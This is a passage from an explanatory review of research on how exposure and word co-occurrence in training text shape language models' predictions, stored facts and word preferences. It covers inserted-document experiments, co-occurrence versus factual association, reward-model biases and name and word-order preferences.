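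The researchers scored the documents as plain text, not as part of a conversation. The result therefore shows that the assistant still predicted the documents slightly better, but it does not show whether the assistant was more likely to use their wording when answering a question.

### Repetition adds up almost in proportion

Some arXiv papers appeared in the training data more than once, with the copies spread over the stage so that no two were in the same batch. The gain at the end of mid-training was almost exactly proportional to the number of exposures.

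| Exposures | Average effect (nats per token) | Effect per exposure | Rise in a typical token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.023 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.020 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.020 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.020 | 17% |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 0.021 | 39% |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 0.023 | 107% |

Each figure for repeated papers comes from about 100 pairs, except the one for 32 exposures, which comes from 40. The spacing of the copies seems to have made little difference. The average effect was 0.0802 when four copies of a paper were spread over the whole stage, and 0.0757 in another group of 60 pairs, where all four copies fell within 1 per cent of the run.

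Proportional growth fits the earlier calculation for repeated steps, in which gains shrink only once the model predicts the text well. Within the range tested, another exposure to a paper the model had already processed many times added about as much as the first exposure. Chang and colleagues found the largest immediate jump after the first exposure. These numbers do not contradict that finding, because they measure what remained at the end.

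Banaei and colleagues also inserted Wikipedia pages that were already in OLMo 2's training data. One more exposure raised the log-probability of these pages by 0.0164 nats per token on average, compared with about 0.018 for Wikipedia pages that were new to the model. The model apparently still learns almost as much from familiar text as from new text. This matters for neutral words, because a word like "mauve" is never new to a model by this stage.

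The study also included text that makes no coherent claims, such as shuffled documents and random tokens, which would come closest to mere co-occurrence. Together with some text written by models, these samples gained 0.0564 nats per token, more than twice as much as real documents. This large gain is weak evidence because the scores for random tokens and model-written text varied erratically between independent runs, and the researchers left the whole group out of their pooled results.

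### Unseen documents also gained

The held-out documents appeared in neither run, yet the new model assigned them a higher likelihood than the control did, by an average of 0.0243 nats per token. This gain is slightly larger than the effect of exposure, and it varied greatly between domains.

| Domain | Inserted tokens (millions) | Gain of unseen documents (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 60.8 | 0.0421 |
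| Edited Wikipedia pages | 4.0 | 0.0044 |
| Other Wikipedia pages | 1.6 | 0.0107 |
| StackExchange | 0.8 | 0.0066 |

The "unseen" pages in the edited group were new only in their exact form, because OLMo 2 had trained on earlier versions of them.

Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain gains this large. When the researchers compared two of the institute's own runs, which differed in the order of the data, documents that appeared in neither run shifted by only 0.0001 nats per token on average. The arXiv domain received by far the most text and also gained the most, which suggests that the model learned something general about arXiv papers, such as their format, style or usual vocabulary. But the gains in the other domains do not follow the amount of inserted text, and differences in software or hardware between the two runs may have contributed.

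This gain comes from all the insertions together and from the removal of the text they replaced, so none of it can be credited to a single document. As an illustration, if the arXiv gain were split equally among the roughly 7,000 inserted copies of arXiv papers, each copy would account for about six millionths of a nat per token. A paper's effect on the model's loss on that same paper was nearly 4,000 times as large. The real contributions were surely unequal, and a paper on a very similar subject may have contributed much more than the rest.

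Speck and Shepard saw a shift of this kind after changing just one row of one batch. At the end of training, one set of altered models differed from the unaltered ones by 0.052 nats on a passage that neither had processed. The researchers attributed this to drift shared by all the altered runs. If they had compared the altered models only with the unaltered ones, they would have mistaken the drift for an effect of the text, which is why both studies needed a second comparison.

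A side experiment by Banaei and colleagues gives evidence that the gain on a single document extends beyond its exact wording. They inserted papers as text derived from LaTeX, a typesetting code, and later scored the same papers as text extracted from PDF files. About 35 per cent of the effect carried over, with a wide confidence interval of 10 to 53 per cent. The two versions share most of their words, so this is a modest spread, similar to the spread to reworded sentences about Mars and much narrower than a spread to a new prompt about the colour of a car.

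### Turning the design into a test of word preference

All these figures measure how well a model predicts a document somebody else wrote, not which word it would choose when several would fit. The order in which a model sees its training texts can also influence what it writes freely. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, using the institute's three runs, which had trained on the same 50 billion tokens in different orders. From 640 tokens written by one 1-billion-parameter model, they could often tell which run had produced the text. The median *p*-value was about 0.006, but in a quarter of trials it was above 0.14. The influence came from the order of the whole stage, and the test did not show which words it favoured.

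A researcher could test word preference by pairing words instead of documents. Each pair would be two versions of the same text that differ in one word, such as a description of a house with "mauve" or "lilac" curtains. The versions would have the same subject, style and length, and a coin flip would decide which one to insert. In a similar pretraining experiment, Wei and colleagues randomly inserted one of two sentences with the same meaning to study whether models memorize exact wording.

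The extra measurement would use prompts that appear in neither version, such as "The colour of the car was". For each model, the researcher would express the forced choice between the two words as a difference in log-probability:

preference = ln P(mauve | prompt) − ln P(lilac | prompt)

The result is the new model's preference minus the control's, with the sign reversed when the coin chose "lilac". An average above zero over many word pairs would mean that a single exposure had shifted word choice on new prompts. Because both words fit the same contexts, a general rise in colour words would cancel out.

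Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used similar safeguards in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, a study of preferences that pass from one model to another. They measured the probability of an animal's name on prompts that invited the model to name a favourite, and subtracted the probability under a matched control model. They also checked prompts about arithmetic and general knowledge, where the animal would be out of place. A test of "mauve" would need similar unrelated prompts, a third word such as "violet" to show whether the probabilities of related words also change, and repeated measurements through mid-training and post-training.

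Detecting the effect would require many word pairs. If the preference varies between pairs by 0.1 nats for unrelated reasons, detecting an average shift of 0.02 nats with 80 per cent probability would take about 155 pairs. If only a tenth of that shift carried over to new prompts, detecting it there would take about 15,500.

A rougher test would need no new training, because Banaei and colleagues plan to release their models and documents. For each existing pair of documents, a researcher could choose a word that appears only in one and a similar word that appears only in the other, without looking at which document was inserted. The original coin flip would have determined which word got the extra exposure. Other inserted documents would contain many of the same words and add noise, so the test would work best with fairly rare words.

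## What a model stores when names merely appear together

A model trained on "The curtains in the hall were mauve" could learn that these curtains are mauve, or only that "mauve" tends to appear near "curtains". Either would make "mauve" more probable after a mention of curtains, so a rise in probability does not show which the model has learned. The difference matters for neutral words because a model can learn only the link between two words from a text that merely mentions them together.

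The experiments mainly test the second claim, that a change carries over to other prompts. They all use repeated training, so they do not show what a single exposure does. They also do not test how long a link lasts once the words stop appearing together.

### Two ways to write the same fact

In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented 20 countries, each with a capital city famous for an animal. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, which is famous for its lion. They then wrote up these 40 facts in two ways.

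Narrative text states each fact directly in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." Referencing text conveys the fact through a label that applies only within one passage. In the paper's example, which uses real names, London is red, Paris is green, Rome is blue, and "The capital city of France is colored in green." Other referencing passages are multiple-choice questions that list the right city with three random ones and end with the correct letter.

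The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 7 billion. Each model trained on only one kind of text and went through it 3 to 20 times. A model trained on narrative text therefore processed 30 to 200 statements of each fact.

Zhang and colleagues describe referencing text as free of statistical co-occurrence because each passage mentions several cities and none stands out, but this is true only within a single passage. The right city appears in every passage about its country, whereas any other city would appear in about 16 per cent of them if drawn at random from the remaining 19. The country and its city therefore still appear together far more often than chance would predict.

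The more important difference may be what the model has to predict. In narrative text, the model often has to predict the city's name straight after the country's. To predict "green" in a referencing passage, it has to connect the country with its capital and then recall that city's colour. Referencing text therefore trains the model to use the link.

### Correct answers without a usable relation

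The researchers first compared probabilities on short prompts, using two ratios:

comparison ratio = P(Copperton | The capital city of Andoria is) / P(another city | The capital city of Andoria is)

negation ratio = P(Copperton | The capital city of Andoria is) / P(Copperton | The capital city of Andoria is not)

Suppose a model gives "Copperton" a probability of 0.8 after "is" and 0.75 after "is not", and gives "Brightwater" 0.001 after "is". The comparison ratio (0.8 / 0.001) is 800, so the model strongly favours the right city. The negation ratio (0.8 / 0.75) is only 1.07, so the model is almost as likely to name Copperton when the sentence denies the fact.

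Models trained on narrative text showed this pattern, with a high comparison ratio and a negation ratio close to 1. Training raised the probability of the city's name even on the negated prompt, where the name was wrong. This fits the earlier account of the last layer, since the two prompts share nearly all their words and probably have similar hidden states. Models trained on referencing text favoured the right city, and their predictions changed when the prompt was negated.

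The researchers then asked five kinds of question, each time after five worked examples:

- a simple question, such as "Which animal is Copperton famous for?"
- the same question with a choice of four answers
- a reverse question, such as "Which city is famous for its lion?"
- an indirect question, such as which of two cities' famous animals runs faster
- a two-step question, such as "Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for?"

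The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The guessing column shows the score for a model that guesses only from the right set of cities, countries or animals.

| Question | Guessing | LLaMA 3 8B, narrative | LLaMA 3 8B, referencing | Gemma 7B, narrative | Gemma 7B, referencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Multiple choice | 25 | 58.2 | 98.8 | 53.1 | 98.8 |
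| Reverse | 5 | 52.5 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 92.5 |
| Indirect | 50 | 65.0 | 84.0 | 55.0 | 68.0 |
| Two-step | 5 | 38.8 | 92.5 | 36.2 | 81.2 |

After narrative training, the models could always produce the right companion word but often could not use the fact for anything else. The larger LLaMA model did no better. It answered every simple question correctly but only 35.0 per cent of the two-step questions, compared with 91.2 per cent after referencing training.

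The multiple-choice scores are weak evidence because two of the three referencing formats are also multiple-choice questions. According to the paper's appendix, training on such a format makes a near-perfect score meaningless. The gap is similar on the two-step questions, which allow a fairer comparison.

However, the narrative models did learn something usable, so the contrast is one of degree. Neither kind of text puts Andoria and the lion in the same passage, so a model that answers a two-step question correctly has probably combined two links. The smaller LLaMA model answered 38.8 per cent of these questions correctly, far more than it would have by guessing.

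The tests also provide little evidence about whether any model learned the relation "capital of". The data pairs each country with one city and each city with one animal, so a model could answer most of the questions using a flexible link that has no particular meaning. A dataset that gave each country both a capital and a different largest city would test this better.

The gap was smaller for real facts. On a set of facts recently added to Wikipedia, the smaller LLaMA model answered 27.4 per cent of multi-step questions correctly before training. Its accuracy rose to 61.3 per cent after training on plain statements and to 74.6 per cent after training on referencing text.

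### Undoing the training layer by layer

To find where the models stored what they had learned, the researchers used layer-wise ablation. They reset one layer's weights to their values before fine-tuning, tested the model, then reset the next layer as well, and continued through the network. They did this once from the first layer up and once from the last layer down. A sharp fall in accuracy shows that the model's performance depended on the changes in the layers just reset.

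After narrative training, accuracy on simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers. Resetting those layers did not change accuracy on the reasoning questions, which depended on the lowest third of the network. After referencing training, the simple questions depended on the lowest third too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models store co-occurrence mostly in the middle layers and usable associations in the lower ones.

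They also used this pattern to improve training. They kept the changes in the lowest third of the network, reset the rest, and trained again on the same narrative text. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 38.8 to 51.2 per cent in the smaller LLaMA model and from 35.0 to 46.2 per cent in the larger one. They argue that the link between the names had already brought the loss as low as it could go, which left the lower layers nothing to learn from until the reset raised the loss again.

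These results show that one part of the training can support simple answers while another supports reasoning, but not that a model keeps bare word associations in a fixed, separate place. When the researchers trained only the lowest ten layers of the smaller LLaMA model, it still answered every simple question but only 40.5 per cent of the two-step ones. The model had apparently learned the co-occurrence in those layers because no others were being trained.

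The model also doesn't need to change its embeddings, which record co-occurrence too. In the largest model, the researchers left the embeddings and the output layer unchanged and trained small matrices added elsewhere. It also answered all the simple questions.

Resetting a layer can also give misleading results, because the other layers have adapted to the changes that resetting removes. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) instead put parts of a fine-tuned model into the original one. They trained four models on invented films and their casts, then used the fine-tuned weights only while each model processed certain words.

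Using them for the first actor's name and for the last token before the answer recovered nearly all the effect of training. Sometimes either position alone was enough. Using them everywhere else recovered almost nothing. In Gemma and LLaMA, the route through the last token relied largely on the final quarter of the layers, well above the layers that Zhang and colleagues identified. A model can therefore have two partly redundant routes to the same fact, and a reset may block one without removing everything the model stored.

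### When the model has the fact but cannot retrieve it

A wrong answer may also mean that the model has learned a fact but cannot retrieve it from that kind of prompt. Jang, Kim and Lee tested this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), using invented countries and capitals in Pythia, an open family of language models. Most of their tests used a version with 410 million parameters.

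In the first stage, one copy of the model trained on 1,000 facts as plain statements. Another copy trained on the same facts both as statements and in four other forms, such as "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies trained on identical statements of 1,000 new facts. Both then completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. When the prompt was a list item, "- Capital of X:", which neither copy had seen in training, the first copy never gave the right answer, while the second gave it 97.7 per cent of the time.

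The first copy had still stored the pairs. Adding one fixed vector to its hidden state just before the answer raised its score on the list form from zero to 92.1 per cent. The researchers had calculated the vector from prompts that did not mention capitals. Training first on mismatched countries and capitals also helped, and a copy trained this way scored 63.9 per cent on the list form.

This may also explain part of the gap that Zhang and colleagues found. Their referencing text included questions with answers, and their narrative text did not, so the referencing models had more practice with questions. But Jang and colleagues did not test two-step reasoning, and the five worked examples before each of Zhang and colleagues' questions should have reduced any difference in familiarity with questions. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from retrieval. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports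 that recall and recognition of facts emerge at different points in training, so the result also depends on when the model is tested.

The most useful result for neutral words is that the model answered more accurately when the end of the prompt matched more of the training sentence. Jang and colleagues tested 16 forms of request on the model that had trained only on statements. It gave the right answer 2 per cent of the time when the request shared only its final word with the training sentence, and 42, 59 and 97 per cent of the time when they shared the final two, three and four words. Putting an unrelated passage of 30 tokens before the request did not change which forms worked. By analogy, training on "The colour was mauve" might affect prompts that end in "colour was" much more than it affects other prompts about colour.

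These scores count only exact answers under greedy decoding, so the right city's probability could rise a lot on the list form while the score stays at zero.

### Rewriting part of OLMo 2's pretraining

Invented facts in fine-tuning are very different from the ordinary text used in pretraining. Studies of pretraining have mostly relied on correlations between word counts and a model's answers. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested for causes in *Rewriting History* by changing the text and training again.

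The researchers used early stages of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and tested simple facts, such as which country a person is a citizen of. They counted a fact as learned at the first saved copy of the model that answered correctly, if all the later copies they tested did too. They then searched the stretch of training text just before that point for documents that mentioned both names. They replaced those documents with unrelated ones, almost always of exactly the same length, and repeated that stretch of training, which lasted 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one.

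The effect depended on how much the researchers removed:

| Change to the text | Share of documents replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove documents that mention both names | 0.5–4.7% | Accuracy fell but stayed 30.7–66.5 percentage points above the baseline |
| Remove documents that mention either name | 17.3–43.7% | The model did not learn the facts |
| Add documents that mention both names | 1.3–9.9% | Accuracy rose, but not to 100% |

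The baseline always picks the most common answer for that type of fact. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in any of the three cases. Repeating the training on identical data gave slightly different results, so the researchers ran each condition five times.

Co-occurrence therefore helps a model learn a fact, but it is not the only cause. The model may have learned part of the fact from earlier text, or from separate documents that each mention only one of the names. Adding documents did not always make the model learn a fact, even though the original model had learned all of these facts by the next saved copy.

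The specific pair of names mattered. In a further test, the researchers replaced the documents with others that expressed the same type of relation between different names. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with unrelated documents.

But the experiment does not isolate the effect of co-occurrence alone, because many documents that mention both names also state the fact. A cleaner test would remove only the documents that mention both names without stating how they are related.

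For exam questions, which often have no obvious pair of names, the researchers chose documents with two search methods, one comparing keywords and the other comparing embeddings. Removing the documents found by the keyword search had a larger effect in every case than removing those found by the embedding search. On science questions from the SciQ set, removing the keyword search's documents cut the smaller model's accuracy from 89.8 to 48.3 per cent, while removing the embedding search's documents cut it to 59.4 per cent. Adding documents from the keyword search raised the larger model's accuracy on a different group of SciQ questions from 11.9 to 59.4 per cent. In one case, on another set of questions, adding documents from the embedding search slightly lowered the smaller model's accuracy, from 15.2 to 13.6 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs.

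The test closest to a choice between neutral words involved pronouns. The models did better on sentences about certain professions when "he" or "she" matched the stereotype. The researchers found training documents that mentioned those professions, switched the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender, and repeated the training. The switch changed at most 0.7 per cent of the tokens, but it reduced the bias in both models, for professions stereotyped as male and as female.

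The result suggests that the words around a job title can change how a model handles the title, even when no text makes a general claim about the job. But the test measured which person in a sentence the model linked to a pronoun, not which words it would choose when writing freely. The groups of test sentences were also small, with 18 to 91 items each.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) also found that removing co-occurrences did not remove the facts. A model trained on Persian text without the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact still predicted many of the facts correctly in Persian, possibly because it had learned them in English. Removing every mention of the first name had a stronger effect, and putting the name back in neutral sentences made the model's answers worse. One suggested explanation is that repeated neutral mentions gave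 the model a shallow representation of the name, which weakened what it had learned from English. If so, neutral text can affect a model's recall of facts as well as the probability of the words it contains.

### Co-occurrence explains less as training continues

Research on symbol grounding, or how words become connected with things in the world, has tracked the role of co-occurrence throughout training. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on transcripts that record conversations with children and describe what is happening around the speakers.

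The researchers gave each word two separate tokens, one for descriptions of the scene and one for speech. At the start of training, the model had no more reason to connect the two tokens for "book" than to connect "book" with "horse". They then measured how much more probable the spoken word became when the scene contained the matching object:

gain = average of ln [ P(spoken "book" | scene with a book) / P(spoken "book" | scene with something else) ]

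They calculated this gain for 100 common nouns at many points in training. For each noun, they also counted the 512-token stretches of training text that contained both tokens for that noun. They then calculated the share of the variation in gain between nouns that the logarithm of this count explained.

In transformers, this share rose sharply early in training and then fell, while the average gain kept growing. The same happened in Mamba-2, a different kind of network, and in transformers that received images instead of written descriptions. In an LSTM, an older type of network, the share kept rising but the gain stayed small. Wu and colleagues conclude that transformers begin with simple co-occurrence and later rely on richer features of the text.

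Despite the fall, co-occurrence must have helped create the link between a word's two tokens, because only the text connected them. The counts became worse at predicting which words had the strongest links, possibly just because common words reached their maximum gain and rarer ones caught up. If one pair appears together 1,000 times and another 200 times, but 100 would have been enough for both to reach the maximum, the counts no longer explain any difference between them.

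In the ordinary language models that Michaelov and colleagues studied, predictions also followed raw frequency and short word sequences less closely as training continued, and the change was greater in larger models. How often "mauve" follows "pale" in the training text therefore probably predicts the behavior of a small model early in training better than that of a large model near the end.

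## Whether frequent words become favoured words

A model that has processed many sentences about mauve curtains gives "mauve" a higher probability after a mention of curtains. Naming mauve when asked for the nicest colour would look more like liking. In people, familiarity alone can lead to liking. *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1965) proposed that repeated exposure to something is enough to improve a person's attitude towards it. Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* describes experiments in which Zajonc showed people nonsense words, unfamiliar written characters and photographs of faces up to 25 times. People tended to prefer the ones they had seen more often. *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues, 2015) found that repetition made neutral and mildly pleasant smells more pleasant but did not change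 ratings of unpleasant or very pleasant ones.

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, looked for a similar effect in language models by repeating statements inside the prompt. Each model played a social media user and read five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. It then rated that statement and three new ones for truth, importance, sentiment and interest. Only one of the four models, Qwen2.5 7B, rated the repeated statements higher on all four qualities, as mere exposure would predict. Gemma 3 4B rated them higher only for truth. GPT-5 nano rated them no truer than new ones, and Llama 3.1 8B rated them slightly truer but lower on other qualities.

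That experiment did not change the models' weights. Most of the evidence for lasting effects comes from comparing trained models with word counts from large text collections. These comparisons reflect many exposures, so they cannot show what a single exposure does.

### Reward models score common words higher

Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, learn from people's choices between answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built from Gemma or Llama language models. They had each one score every token in its vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama, as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

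The researchers then checked whether words that are common in written and spoken English received higher scores. The table shows in how many of the ten models these words scored higher by a statistically significant margin.

| Question | Frequency alone | After controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The control for sentiment matters because positive words tend to be more common in English than negative ones. "Love" might score higher than "felicity" because it is more common, but a common positive word could also outscore a rare negative one because it is positive. For the "best" question, sentiment and frequency affect scores in the same direction, and most of the apparent frequency effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for sentiment. For "worst", negative words tend to score higher,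 so sentiment works against frequency, and controlling for it made the frequency effect slightly more widespread.

The "worst" results are the best reason to think that this effect is not approval. Suppose that a common word's advantage over a rare one has two parts: *f*, which applies whatever the question, and *a*, which comes from approval and changes sign when the question asks for something bad:

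advantage under "best" = f + a

advantage under "worst" = f − a

If the common word scores 1.0 point higher under "best" and 0.6 higher under "worst", then *f* is 0.8 and *a* is only 0.2. If approval alone explained the first gap, the common word would score 1.0 point lower under "worst". A word that scores higher on both questions has an advantage as an answer, whether or not the answer is a compliment.

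Frequency may not be the only source of that advantage. Common words are easier to understand, and people who compare answers may reasonably prefer a familiar word to an obscure one. Some words also suit almost any question. Christian and colleagues found that "depends" and "impossible" scored well as answers to both "best" and "worst". So did the rare word "sonder", which a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

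The researchers suggest that the advantage of common words comes from the base model, the language model that developers turn into a reward model. A base model learns word frequencies during pretraining, and preference training may not completely remove their influence. But the study measured word frequencies in general English, not in the models' own training text. We also can't learn much about neutral words from the sentiment control, because one of its two word lists classifies every word as positive or negative, with no neutral category for words like "mauve".

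### Differences that survive preference training

In a second study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced another bias in reward models back to pretraining. They compared two groups of words that psychologists use to study values. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. The researchers scored 263 words with the same ten reward models, using 54 versions of the question.

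When the question asked for something good, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring tokens in the Gemma models were communion words and none were agency words. In the Llama models, an average of 3.67 were communion words and 2.33 were agency words. The difference between the two families was about 0.4 standard deviations.

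The pattern reversed when the question asked for something bad. Frequency alone would not cause this reversal, so this bias resembles approval more than the general advantage of common words does.

To find the source, the researchers looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the words as answers. The same difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions of these models, so it existed before anyone trained a reward model.

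They also searched the whole vocabulary for the words on which the two language models differed most. In theory, training a model on rewards multiplies each answer's probability by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. One can therefore treat the difference between two models' log-probabilities as a hidden reward that would turn one model into the other. But the largest differences often involve junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. The researchers therefore weighted each difference by the word's average probability:

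score = ½ (p + q) (ln q − ln p)

Here *p* is the word's probability in Gemma and *q* its probability in Llama. A word that rises from 0.1 in Llama to 0.5 in Gemma scores 0.48. One that rises from one in a billion to one in ten million becomes 100 times as likely but scores less than one millionth. On the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest score, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that the researchers tested. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

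Preference training narrowed the gap but often did not close it. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical settings and the same human comparisons. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first 4,000 steps, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. In runs with different amounts of data, it took about 100,000 comparisons or more to mostly close the gap.

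Even that number was not always enough. Reward models built from Qwen, another family of language models, still differed from the Gemma and Llama ones after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000. That team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its bias.

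This is good evidence that later training can leave traces of pretraining, but it applies only partly to neutral words. People who compare answers have opinions about love and freedom, so the preference data can directly counteract an inherited bias. They rarely have a reason to favour "mauve" over "lilac", so an inherited difference between those words might last longer, but it might also be small enough for unrelated changes to outweigh it. In OLMo 2, the average effect of a single exposure mostly survived post-training, but the effects on individual documents changed a great deal.

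The study also does not show that word counts caused the difference between Gemma and Llama. One model's training text might praise freedom more often without using the word more often. To connect a preference with frequency, researchers need to compare a model's choices with word counts.

### The order of word pairs

English speakers usually say "bread and butter", although "butter and bread" means the same thing. Pairs like this are useful for testing neutral preferences because both orders contain the same words, so any general advantage "bread" has from being short, common or pleasant largely cancels out.

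Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, tested 594 pairs on eight language models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. They put the words "Next item:" before each pair and calculated the probability of each order by multiplying the probabilities of its three words. They then took the logarithm of the ratio:

preference = ln [ P(bread and butter) / P(butter and bread) ]

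The researchers compared these preferences with counts from Google's collection of word sequences. In their regression, they controlled for how often each pair occurs in either order and for a score for general rules of English, such as the tendency to put short words before long ones.

The counts for each order had a strong effect in every model, with regression coefficients ranging from 3.07 in Llama 2 7B to 5.64 in Llama 3 8B. For a pair of average overall frequency, the odds of alphabetical order were about 22 to 280 times as high if the pair always appeared in that order as if it never did. In seven of the eight models, the effect was clearly stronger for more common pairs.

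Neither control had a clear effect of its own. The general rules did not help predict the models' choices. People rely on such rules for pairs they have rarely encountered, so the models seem to depend more on counts than people do.

Houghton and colleagues conclude that the models' preferences come from experience with each particular pair. But the counts are not from the models' own training text, and a model could still use general rules for pairs it has never encountered. *Black Big Boxes* (2024), which examined the order of adjectives in phrases like "big black boxes", supports this possibility. Counts of two-word sequences accounted for much of the models' behaviour, but the models also did well at ordering adjectives in combinations that had not appeared in their training text.

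The direction of a preference is easier to predict than its strength. In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 75 pairs of concepts in each of eight languages. The models often favoured the more common order, especially when writers strongly preferred it, but their probabilities matched less closely with how often writers used each order. For example, if writers put one word first 60 per cent of the time and a model gives that order a probability of 95 per cent, the model has the right direction but overstates the preference. Many pairs in Indonesian and Turkish showed this kind of mismatch.

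Language models also often favour one order of names over another, even when both orders state the same fact, as with "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raúl Maradona" and the same sentence with the names swapped. A team led by Yuan He at Oxford found that this preference tracks OLMo's public pretraining text, according to Ai2's *Olmo and equivalent facts* (2025).

Word order is therefore a fairly convincing case of a neutral preference that follows co-occurrence. The preference doesn't require anything like approval, since putting "bread" or "butter" first doesn't praise it. But it concerns how a model arranges two words it is already going to use, so it isn't evidence that the model would mention bread more often.

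### Popularity judgements in OLMo

*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compared models' choices with counts from the models' own training text. The researchers searched the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B for the names of people, places, organisations, works of art and products. From a random sample of each of these five types, they selected the 200 entities mentioned least in the text and the 200 mentioned most, 2,000 in total.

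The researchers showed the models two names at a time and asked which was more popular. They asked three times, took the majority answer, and used the results to rank the names. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the counts, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around zero when they are unrelated. For comparison, they did the same with Wikipedia page views. The table gives averages over the five types.

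| Entities | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Wikipedia page views |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.737 | 0.795 | 0.755 |
| 200 least mentioned of each type | 0.283 | 0.308 | 0.101 |
| 200 most mentioned of each type | 0.450 | 0.509 | 0.408 |

The models' choices matched the counts better than their direct estimates did. When the researchers asked for a popularity score from 0 to 1,000, the scores' correlations with the counts over all entities were 0.614 for the smaller model and 0.753 for the larger one.

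The high correlations in the first row partly reflect how the researchers chose the entities. They left out entities mentioned a moderate number of times, so a model could do well by telling the famous from the obscure. A model that ranked every frequently mentioned entity above every rarely mentioned one, but ordered each group at random, would still have a correlation of 0.75. The lower two rows are a better guide to how finely the models follow the counts. They show a moderate relationship for famous names and a weak one for obscure names.

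Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow training counts more closely than they follow real-world popularity. The published correlations do not quite establish this, because they relate the judgements to the counts and page views to the counts, but not the judgements to page views.

Popularity is also a question of fact, and how often a name appears in training text is sensible evidence of it, because people write more about popular things. The result shows that models retain usable information about frequency from pretraining even after post-training, since the researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions. It does not show that the models favour frequent names when popularity is irrelevant.

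### Choices between ordinary words

Frequency has a smaller effect in experiments that ask models to choose between equally good words. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports one of the few tests in which almost nothing else could guide the choice. The researchers compared two randomly chosen words as endings for a meaningless sequence. They had tried to match the words' frequency, but the exact form of one was more common on average. The models gave that word a slightly higher probability, but this preference disappeared when the researchers asked them to choose between the two.

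In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose which of two first names they preferred. The names were about 200 of the most common in the 2020 US census. Each pair appeared in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question, for 20,000 comparisons per model.

| Feature of the name | Share of choices won, across the five models |
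|---|---|
| More common in the census | 45–52% |
| More popular for babies born in 2020 | 65–75% |
| More popular for babies born in 1960 | 34–42% |
| Starts with a vowel | 60–76% |

A name's overall frequency made no clear difference to the models' choices. This does not rule out an effect of exposure, because all the names were common and census figures do not measure how often a name appears in training text. Still, names from 1960 have probably had more time to accumulate in books and news reports, and the models tended not to choose them. Recent fashion and the sound of a name predicted the choices better than overall frequency did.

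The same study found that the models preferred the larger number in 70 to 79 per cent of comparisons between whole numbers below 1,000. Smaller numbers generally appear more often in text, so this preference runs against frequency too.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees and tools, and in one further prompt to pick any word. Most models answered each prompt eight times. Their answers were very similar. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95 per cent of those for tools.

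Word frequency partly explained which answers the models gave. Within categories, more common words tended to appear more often, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.30, but the favourite was the most common word in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", yet "carrot" made up 92 per cent of the 828 vegetable answers, while "potato" appeared only 4 times. On average, favourites received 63 per cent of the answers, compared with the 12 per cent they would have received if models had picked from the same answers in proportion to how common the words are.

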